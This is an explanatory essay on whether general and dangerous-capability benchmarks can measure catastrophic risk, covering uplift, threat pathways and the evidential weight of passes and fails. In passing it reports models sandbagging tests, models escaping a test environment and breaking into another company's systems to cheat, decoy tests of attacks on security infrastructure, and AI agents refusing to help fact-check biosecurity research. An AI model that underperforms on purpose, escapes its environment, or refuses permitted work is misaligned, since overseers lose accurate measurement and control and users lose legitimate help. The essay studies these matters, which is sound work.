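# Whether standard AI benchmarks can measure capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk

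## What benchmarks measure and what catastrophic risk depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models, scoring the answers automatically or by a set rule. Developers publish benchmark results with nearly every new model. Most are results from general capability benchmarks, which test broad skills such as coding, mathematics, reasoning and science knowledge, and which their makers did not design to measure danger. Developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm in a particular way, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. The results appear in the system card, a report that the developer publishes with the model and that includes its safety tests. Companies rely partly on these results to decide how heavily to guard a model,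 and governments rely partly on them to judge whether a model is a threat.

A benchmark score only measures how one model performs on one set of tasks. But a catastrophe requires someone who wants to cause it (or a model acting on its own), the money and materials to attempt it, enough skill to complete every stage, and defences that fail.

### How a benchmark works

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A question of this type might be, "A baker fills four trays with twelve rolls each and sells thirty. How many rolls remain?" The phenomenon is mathematical reasoning over several steps, the task is to answer the question, and the metric is exact match. A program compares the model's answer with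 the stored one (18) and awards a point only if they match. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

Exact match is the most common metric, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part. It works badly when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of an expert-level test called Humanity's Last Exam, gives the model one attempt at each question and lets it answer in its own words. A second language model judges whether the answer matches the reference, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

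A benchmark score of 60% could be excellent or poor, so careful benchmark makers also give the tasks to people and report the result as a human baseline. Bean and colleagues found human baselines for only 32.4% of benchmarks. The choice of people also matters, since the same score would look quite different against undergraduates than against experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 compares the model's performance on an RNA-design problem with that of 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning and biology.

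The general tests that developers report today mostly involve long pieces of work. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later model, lists results on tests including FrontierCode and FrontierSWE (programming), AutomationBench (business workflows), OSWorld (operating a computer), Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) and Humanity's Last Exam. *AI Model Evaluations*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, explains how the firm combines nine such tests into a capability index, a single number for a model's general ability. Anthropic's table puts two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test in the same columns as the general tests. According to a footnote, each laboratory's score on one of the cybersecurity tests, CyScenarioBench, comes from different tasks, so the 76.3% for Anthropic's model and the 61% for OpenAI's are not directly comparable.

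Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, which studies traits such as personality that can't be measured directly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high mark would not predict success with larger numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds a statistical check. Scores on several tests of one ability should agree with one another, and should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. In the 2025 review, 53.4% of the articles offered at least some evidence of construct validity.

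Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the top that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. The standard example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best MMLU score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, close to a practical ceiling of about 93% set by errors in roughly 6.5% of the questions.

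### Tests that begin with a threat

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts instead from a threat pathway, the sequence of steps by which a particular actor would get from intention to large-scale harm. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, requires such a threat model before any capability can be called dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno uses the image of a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The ladder is what the actor already has, such as expertise, money, materials and staff, and a model may add rungs to it. A state weapons programme starts much higher up than a lone novice, so the same extra rungs can bring the programme to the gate while leaving the novice far below it.

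Companies define their capability thresholds partly by who would use the model. These thresholds are the levels of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Both thresholds cover biology, but Anthropic tests for CB-1 with virology questions and tasks about acquiring known pathogens, and for CB-2 with design problems that only specialists do well. Even "novice" may be too coarse a label. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release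 Risk Management* (2026) sorts actors by six attributes, arguing that two actors who fit the same loose description can pose quite different risks.

When a company compares a model with a threshold, it may try to rule out a dangerous capability, which means using a result as evidence that the capability is absent. It may also rule the capability in, which means using a result as evidence that it is present. In 2026, OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, then concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had them. One way for a model to meet the "critical" threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

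When the attacker is human, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If 10% of novices finish a task using the internet alone and 20% finish it using the internet and a model, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, developers typically test models in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sophisticated cyberattacks; and autonomous AI research and development. Some also test whether a model could deceive its overseers and undermine their control. The tests take four main forms.

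- Question sets resemble ordinary benchmarks with more worrying subject matter. The Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and WMDP are the ones that recur in biology. They are quick and cheap.
- In agent tasks the model works through many steps with software tools. Some take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which an attack can unfold safely.
- Expert red-teaming puts specialists in the attacker's seat. Anthropic's experts developed catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1 and rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The median among the biologists was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, which suggests how much such ratings depend on the rater.
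- Uplift trials split participants into groups with and without the model and compare how they do.

The trials come closest to testing whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they are also the slowest and most expensive evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run them for every model, and Anthropic says it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. Much of the routine evidence therefore comes from question sets and agent tasks.

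### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Safety tests measure three different properties, and a single score can combine them. A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. Its propensity is what it tends to do when several actions are available. Its safeguards are the refusals, filters and access rules that limit what users can get it to do.

OpenAI reported figures for Astra's capability, tendency and safeguards. On capability, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure tendency, OpenAI set up decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden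 cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more dangerous capabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol but was safer on the other two measures.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 use the same network with the same learned weights and differ only in their safeguards. A test of the guarded version may reveal little about what the network can do. When outside firms tested its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, the safeguards passed some questions to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index, and that Artificial Analysis published a score that included the weaker model's answers.

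For this reason, evaluators measuring capability usually weaken the safeguards first. This is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. Anthropic, for example, gave most of its red-teamers a version of its model without the usual harmlessness training, and added extended thinking, web search and research tools. The Frontier Model Forum defends this approach by arguing that even attackers with few resources can get around refusals through trickery or cheap retraining.

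Which property matters most depends on the threat. A criminal needs a capable model and a way past its safeguards, whereas a model that causes harm unprompted needs both the capability and a tendency to act that way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had, without being asked, escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat.

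### Four steps from a score to a risk

Anyone who reads a benchmark score as a sign of catastrophic risk makes four inferences, each of which can fail separately: from the score to an underlying ability, from that ability to assistance for a real actor, from that assistance to a completed threat pathway, and from a completed pathway to expected harm.

A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may have seen the test material during training, which inflates its score. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra also did well on that set, which makes memorised answers a poor explanation for its result. Scores can also understate ability because of weak elicitation, refusals or sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio,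 Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models sandbagged. Evidence on how well scores reflect ability comes from audits of test questions, statistics on which scores rise together across models, studies of saturated tests, and experiments that vary the prompts, tools and computing time.

A capable model may still be of little use to a particular person. Anthropic's red-teamers found that the model gave quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and that it guessed some yields and doses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. An expert may already know most of what the model can offer. Trials in which novices attempt biology problems at a computer, with and without a model, give direct evidence of how much it helps them.

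To carry out a plan, the actor also needs equipment, such as centrifuges or a laboratory, and practical skill. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and usually learned by doing. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, but a 2025 laboratory trial found no significant effect on completing the work itself. The gap between planning an attack and carrying it out is much narrower for cyberattacks, because every step happens on computers. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host machine. The relevant evidence on whether actors can complete an attack comes from laboratory trials, cyber ranges and the record of real vulnerabilities.

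The passage from a completed pathway to expected harm involves quantities that no test of a model can measure. Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of potential actors, the likelihood that they pursue harm and their chance of success in real conditions. As a rough formula:

expected harm = number of capable actors × chance that each tries × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

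Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups would attempt an attack over some period, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. A model that doubles each group's chance raises that number to 0.2. If only two groups would try, the same uplift raises it from 0.002 to 0.004. An uplift trial could at best measure the doubling. Estimates of the number of groups and their initial chance of success have to come from expert judgement, incidents and observation of how people use deployed systems, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to combine them.

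The automation of AI research fits this scheme loosely. The actor is usually the developer itself, and the worry is that very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic treats two things as signs of danger, a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI and a model close to replacing its research staff. Scores on research tasks are evidence only to the extent that they track the pace of AI progress, so the relevant comparison is between benchmark trends and the speed of work inside the companies.

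### Two starting views

On one view, general benchmark scores are a usable proxy for danger. Skills such as scientific understanding and problem-solving contribute to almost every task, including harmful ones, so a model that does worse than another on all of them is probably worse at weapons work too. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers reasoning this way when a new model scores consistently below one they have already judged safe. General tests are also cheap to run and may detect jumps in capability that a narrow test misses.

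Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took the idea further in November 2026 by proposing industry-wide limits on AI development. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities to appear as perplexity falls, but he does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them today. The possibility of such untested abilities is probably the best argument for a general measure, because a threat-specific test can only cover threats that somebody has thought of. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models cut each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece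 and makes a naive comparison misleading. Measuring perplexity per character would avoid that distortion but would not show how perplexity relates to any particular harm.

The opposing view is that only threat-specific tests count. Musheno argues that as models become more intelligent, their danger does not increase evenly across domains, because it also depends on the actor, the workflow and the surroundings. A broad score averages over these factors. A model could be below the frontier overall and still have the one skill that a given attacker lacks. The Frontier Model Forum allows for this case when it says that a new ability to assist with laboratory work could warrant thorough testing whatever the general scores.

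In practice, developers use general scores for models far below a threshold and specific tests for those near it. The Forum reasons that close to a threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could correspond to meaningful progress towards the danger. The remaining disagreement is largely about an empirical question, whether models with similar general scores also give attackers similar amounts of help.

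## What a high or low score can prove

A company might want to know whether its new model could coach a novice through making a virus. In one kind of test, the model is given a description of a failed laboratory procedure and has to find the fault. A coach would have to do this often, so a model that does badly on the test would probably coach badly too. A model that does well might still give instructions that a novice can't follow, or be no help in getting the materials. A low score is therefore some evidence that the model couldn't coach a novice, while a high score is much weaker evidence that it could. This holds only if a dangerous model would need the skill being tested, and if the testers got the model to do its best.

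### Why a fail can be stronger evidence than a pass

Some illustrative figures show how large the difference can be. Say that 20% of models like this one are really dangerous. A dangerous model passes the test 95% of the time. A harmless one passes 60% of the time, because the test covers only part of what a dangerous model has to do. The results for 1,000 such models would look like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
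|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| All models | 670 | 330 | 1,000 |

Of the 670 models that pass, 190 are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability of danger from 20% to about 28%, which would change few people's minds. Only 10 of the 330 models that fail are dangerous, so a fail lowers the probability from 20% to about 3%.

The odds that a model is dangerous after any test result equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance that a dangerous model gets the result, divided by the chance that a harmless one does. For a pass, it is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. For a fail, it is 0.05 / 0.40, or one eighth. The starting odds are 1 to 4, so a fail lowers them to 1 to 32.

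How much a fail proves depends heavily on dangerous models passing 95% of the time. If weak elicitation lowered that rate to 70%, 60 dangerous models would fail alongside the 320 harmless ones, and a model that failed would have about a 16% chance of being dangerous. The pass rate of harmless models matters too, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows for attacks on a model's safeguards. If an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one, its failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it works 85% of the time on a safe model, its failure cuts those odds by only a third.

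Developers rarely publish these rates. Kaur, a researcher at the security firm APIsec, recommends measuring the first with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their procedure detects the capability in them. But if the new model sandbags and the reference model does not, the control will make the test look more sensitive than it is.

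Tests of safeguards and tendencies can also miss rare behaviour. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model which gave harmful answers to one in 1,000 such requests would still have a 59% chance of giving none across all 520. An attacker who sent 5,000 requests would almost certainly get at least one harmful answer. Finding no harmful answers on AdvBench supports only the claim that the model's rate of harmful answers is probably below about 1 in 174, and only for requests similar to those in the set.

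### What a safety case has to assume

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that test results set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. When a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much, so one harmful answer is enough to show that the model can produce it. When it fails, they know only that their own methods did not get it to succeed.

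Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that a failed test is not strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. In the worked example, a fail cut the probability of danger from 20% to 3%, but that result depends on the assumption that a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators have no principled way to establish such a figure.

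They do allow an exception for misuse. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model, even if they don't find the true limit of its ability. An evaluator who can retrain the model, and who has a version without safety training, has a large advantage over a criminal using the public product. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, and evaluators may not be able to match a state at all. If the concern is a model acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, and the model might use abilities that no tester discovered.

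Even the lower bound applies only to a narrow range of tasks. A model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions of the same kind, but it may not do as well in a real attack. The biochemist Steph Batalis points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that spotting errors which testers have inserted into a published protocol does not show that a model can help someone whose experiment has failed. A multiple-choice format can also inflate a model's apparent ability. Many people who could not name the capital of Laos unprompted would choose correctly between London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane.

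A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what a safety case must assume if it relies on a model having failed tests. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. The tasks they test must be necessary for the harm, so that a model that fails them cannot cause it another way. For example, a model that cannot assemble a virus might still help someone steal one. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's abilities adequately, which for misuse means at least as well as an attacker could.

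Companies also test current models to decide whether it is safe to train the next one. This further assumes that milder "precursor" abilities will appear before the dangerous ones, with a gap long enough for somebody to notice and respond. A model could acquire both at once if they depended on the same skill. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the length of the gap, or even for showing that there will be one.

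They want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development where the justification is inadequate. By their own account, nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so a strict regulator would have to stop work on frontier models at once. Even someone who rejects this proposal can use the list to see what a company is assuming when it calls a model safe because of a low score.

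Doubt that tests can rule out a dangerous capability is fairly widespread. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also describes current tests as insufficient to do so. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers' biological tests, quotes Anthropic taking the same position on the risks that its policy then called ASL-3. Anthropic did not conclude from this that its model was dangerous. A company can easily be unable to either confirm a danger or rule it out, like the tester in the worked example who is left with a probability of 28% after the model passes.

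### From one step to a whole attack

A correct judgement about one ability doesn't establish how much that ability adds to a threat pathway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a pathway into steps, estimates the chance of success at each one, and uses benchmarks as indicators for single steps. Experts judge how a score relates to a step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that an imaginary model could solve on a hacking benchmark. The experts then estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop and deploy malware successfully.

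Take an illustrative attack with four steps: making a workable plan, getting the materials, doing the technical work and deploying the result. Let the chances of success be 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The chance of completing all four is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0075, or 0.75%.

A model that raises the chance of success at planning from 30% to 90% triples the attack's overall chance of success to 2.25%, but almost 98 attempts in 100 still fail. Even a perfect planner could not raise the overall chance above 2.5%, because the other three steps are difficult. A benchmark of planning ability would measure only the rise from 30% to 90%.

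When a model helps with more than one step, the effects multiply. If the same model also raised the chance of successful deployment from 10% to 30%, the overall figure would be 6.75%, nine times the original. Evaluators who tested the two abilities separately might consider each improvement tolerable and miss the combined effect.

The importance of a rise of 1.5 percentage points in an attack's chance of success depends on the harm. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, expected deaths per attempt rise from 750 to 2,250. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through a realistic version, in which an individual or a group of up to five people tries to start an epidemic. AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers to plan.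 Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%, so the calculation is probably more useful for showing which assumptions matter than as a forecast. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed it, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

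Multiplying the success rates for each step gives the correct chance of completing them all if each rate is measured among people who have already completed the earlier steps. But a separate test of each step usually measures the success rate among everyone who attempts it. The two rates differ when the same people tend to succeed at every step.

Half of the groups in the example might be skilled, with chances of 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.19, and half unskilled, with chances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.01. The averages for the four steps are still 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. But the skilled groups complete the whole attack about 6% of the time and the unskilled ones almost never do, so the overall rate is about 3%, four times the product of the averages. If a model then raises the unskilled groups' chance at the first step from 0.1 to 0.9, average success at that step rises from 30% to 70%, but the overall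 rate barely changes because those groups still fail at later steps. When the steps are dependent, multiplying their average success rates can therefore understate the danger of an attack and overstate the effect of AI on it.

Righetti treats perseverance as one source of this dependence, since people who keep trying are more likely to succeed at both the laboratory work and the practical side of an attack. Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. AI might also affect how many people try. The estimate of a 1.0% annual risk assumes that people without a biology doctorate become twice as likely to make an attempt.

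Murray and colleagues warn against dividing a pathway too finely. Small steps are easier to match with benchmarks, but a detailed chain leaves out routes that nobody thought of. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate neighbouring steps, and then the product of their estimates doesn't correspond to any attack that somebody could carry out.

### The critics of the biological evidence

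In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research on biological weapons with this whole pathway in mind and found the evidence weak. Showing that a model increases the risk requires a sound threat model and a robust way of testing it, and they thought the field was short of both. One early study suggested that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies made that comparison and mostly found no statistically significant benefit from using a chatbot. They covered gathering information and writing plans. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had followed the effect of better information through to the later stages of an attack, which require laboratory skill, equipment and materials.

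The researchers concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk. The criticism of the methods is persuasive, but it weakens the case that the models were safe as much as the case that they were dangerous. A study with a few dozen participants may find no significant benefit from using a model because it is too small to detect one.

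The recommendation to analyse the whole pathway is good, but nobody can test every step. No ethical researcher would ask participants to release a pathogen, so the chance of success at the final steps will always be an estimate. A model can also matter without helping with every step, as the planning assistant example shows.

The judgement about immediate risk also dates from 2024. A public dashboard from SecureBio, an organisation that builds biological tests for AI, now shows frontier models scoring above human experts. The tests are done on a computer, so the scores do not address the point about equipment and manual skill, but they make it much harder to argue that the models lack the relevant knowledge.

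### Tests that would be alarming to pass

A pass on an easy test means little, so evaluators could build a harder test that harmless models almost never pass. Suppose the starting probability of danger is still 20%, but harmless models pass only 5% of the time and dangerous ones 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 100 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones would pass, so a pass raises the probability of danger to 71%. A fail lowers it only to about 12%, because half of the dangerous models fail too. The hard test is therefore better at confirming danger than at ruling it out, while the easy test is the reverse, so a company that wants to do both needs both kinds of test.

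Righetti argues for harder tests because of how companies have responded to progress. When a model passes a test, sceptics point out that real weapons work is more difficult, and the company commissions a somewhat harder test. If this continues, a model could become dangerous before anyone has evidence strong enough to justify expensive precautions. The alternative is to decide in advance what result would justify those precautions and design the test accordingly. One threshold in Righetti's report uses a randomised trial in which people with science or engineering degrees have three months in a laboratory to produce an influenza virus from start to finish. A model crosses the threshold if it raises their success rate by 10 percentage points.

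A result like that would be difficult to attribute to textbook recall, but the choice of 10 points is a judgement, and people who had not agreed to it beforehand could dispute it afterwards. The trial would also show no uplift if most participants succeeded with the internet alone, although the danger to the public would then be severe.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and biologists for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% when respondents learned that a real laboratory trial had found no significant benefit from AI. A hypothetical repeat of the trial, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, would have raised the median to 0.7%. This suggests that an alarming result would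 move opinion more than the reassuring one did, as one would expect of a hard test, but that even a fivefold uplift would only roughly double the perceived risk.

High scores may raise experts' risk estimates more when considered together with other abilities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Because the question combined the capabilities, the answer does not show how much the test result alone would have raised the estimate.

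### Cheap evidence and costly mistakes

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: arguments from first principles, tests on a computer such as benchmarks, laboratory trials with people, and real incidents and near misses. It defends benchmarks on practical grounds. Laboratory trials take months, and companies release models faster than that. A large trial also costs millions of dollars, whereas a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands to develop and far less to run on each new model. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube experiments in drug development, which researchers use even though only a clinical trial can show whether a drug works.

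Low cost is a good reason to use benchmarks, but running a flawed test on every new model repeats the flaw. SecureBio proposes checking the cheap tests against the expensive trials. Researchers would record where a model's advice failed participants in the laboratory, then see whether the same weakness appears on a benchmark. If benchmark and trial results were correlated across several models, the benchmark could stand in for the trial. This is still only a plan, and SecureBio considers only one trial so far large enough to count.

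Such a link would be most useful after a trial that found no uplift, because that result starts to go out of date immediately. A trial that finds uplift remains relevant when the next model comes out, since the new model will probably be at least as capable.

SecureBio also values benchmarks for ruling out danger. A model that scores badly despite good elicitation, and clearly lacks certain knowledge, probably does not pose the corresponding risk. But frontier models already score above the expert baselines on SecureBio's own dashboard, so developers can seldom use that argument for the models that worry people most.

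SecureBio adds that a false all-clear about biological weapons does far more harm than a false alarm. Under Kaur's rule for weighing the two errors, if releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a harmless one, a company should release a model only when the odds that it is dangerous are below 1 to 100. In the first worked example, the model that failed the test still had odds of 1 to 32, which is too high for release. A second fail on an equally good test would bring the odds down to 1 to 256, provided that the tests did not share a weakness such as poor prompting. Because a false all-clear is so harmful, a low score has to be stronger evidence of safety, which makes benchmarks harder to use in the way SecureBio recommends.

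Under the same rule, a pass in that example would not have changed the decision, because the odds of danger were already 1 to 4 before the test, far too high for release without further safeguards. Only failed tests could have changed what the company should do.

False alarms also do harm. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner eventually did the checking by hand. Such delays are trivial compared with an epidemic, but halting a model's development would be very expensive. The ratio of 100 to 1 therefore depends on the response, and evidence too weak to justify a halt could still justify a filter on virology questions.

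## What the tests ask and how company reports use them

A low score is reassuring only if the test measures a capability that a dangerous model would need. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions about such capabilities in six well-known benchmarks. Among 194,955 questions, it found 17 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, 31 about offensive hacking, and none about evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research.

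### Looking for danger in general benchmarks

The categories come from the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act, which developers of the most powerful models can sign to show that they comply with the act. The code lists 13 capabilities, such as hacking and long-term planning, and nine propensities, such as hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact. Prandi and colleagues read the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these: MMLU, BBQ (a test of social bias), Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA. They added Humanity's Last Exam, which did not appear in those reports. MMLU supplied 115,700 of the questions.

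A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled every question. The researchers checked its labels by labelling a sample of 597 questions themselves, and agreement was good. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But if CBRN questions are as rare as the model found, the sample probably contained none, so the check provides little evidence about whether the model can recognise them.

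Some of the labels also look wrong. The model labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which seems implausible for three quarters of an academic exam. In MMLU, a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination, which is largely why more than half of all the questions were put in that category.

These errors matter less for the small categories. Even if the model missed nine out of ten CBRN questions, the six benchmarks would contain only about 170 of them, fewer than one in a thousand questions.

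The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests such as HumanEval and mathematics tests such as GSM8K because they saw little direct connection with safety. But writing code is a large part of AI research, so when they found that no benchmark tested the ability to do AI research, they had already excluded the ones most likely to be relevant. They also left out dangerous-capability evaluations, including the SecureBio tests that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported.

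Prandi and colleagues defend the selection as a comparison between what the code requires and what companies most commonly publish. The result is convincing on that narrower point, since an MMLU score gives almost no direct evidence about weapons capabilities. It doesn't mean that companies do not test for those capabilities. Sorting questions by topic also ignores the skills they require. For example, a question about ordinary cell biology does not count as a CBRN question, although somebody making a biological weapon might need to know the answer.

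Broad categories can make coverage look better than it is. Prandi and colleagues grouped capabilities and propensities under the code's four large-scale risks, and 3,396 questions (1.7%) fell under CBRN risks. Of these, 3,210 are about lawlessness or a tendency to do harm, and only the original 17 are about CBRN threats themselves.

### Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

A benchmark can cover the right subject and still measure it badly. For their review of construct validity, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, none later than 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, then used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. To qualify, a paper had to deal with the capabilities of language models, report results on a test, use only text or images, and introduce a new or substantially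 modified benchmark. Twenty-nine experts applied these criteria by hand and answered a set of questions about each of the 445 papers that qualified. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52), so the review's percentages are approximate.

Most of the papers (78%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 27% took at least some of their questions from whatever material was easily available, and 38% reused earlier benchmarks or human exams. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

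Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the ability precisely.
- Measure that ability and nothing else.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
- Disclose the limits of any reused material.
- Check whether models have seen the questions in training.
- Use statistics when comparing models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
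- Justify the connection between the test and its real-world use.

They apply the list to GSM8K and find it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A company that draws a conclusion about bioterrorism from a model's results on virology problems is making a much larger inference and has more to justify.

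*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know about, using triggers fixed in advance, and that 79% rely mainly on the share of answers that pass or fail. On a pass-fail test, an insult and a workable attack plan can each count as one failure. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The review covers mainstream academic work, so it misses private company tests and those that specialists published elsewhere.

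### Three tests of dangerous biology

WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, the biology tests that recur in company reports, ask for quite different things.

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the test's developers first worked out how a model might help with biological, chemical and computer attacks. Academics and consultants then wrote four-choice questions about knowledge an attacker might need, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The biology questions cover subjects such as the history of biological weapons and laboratory methods in virology.

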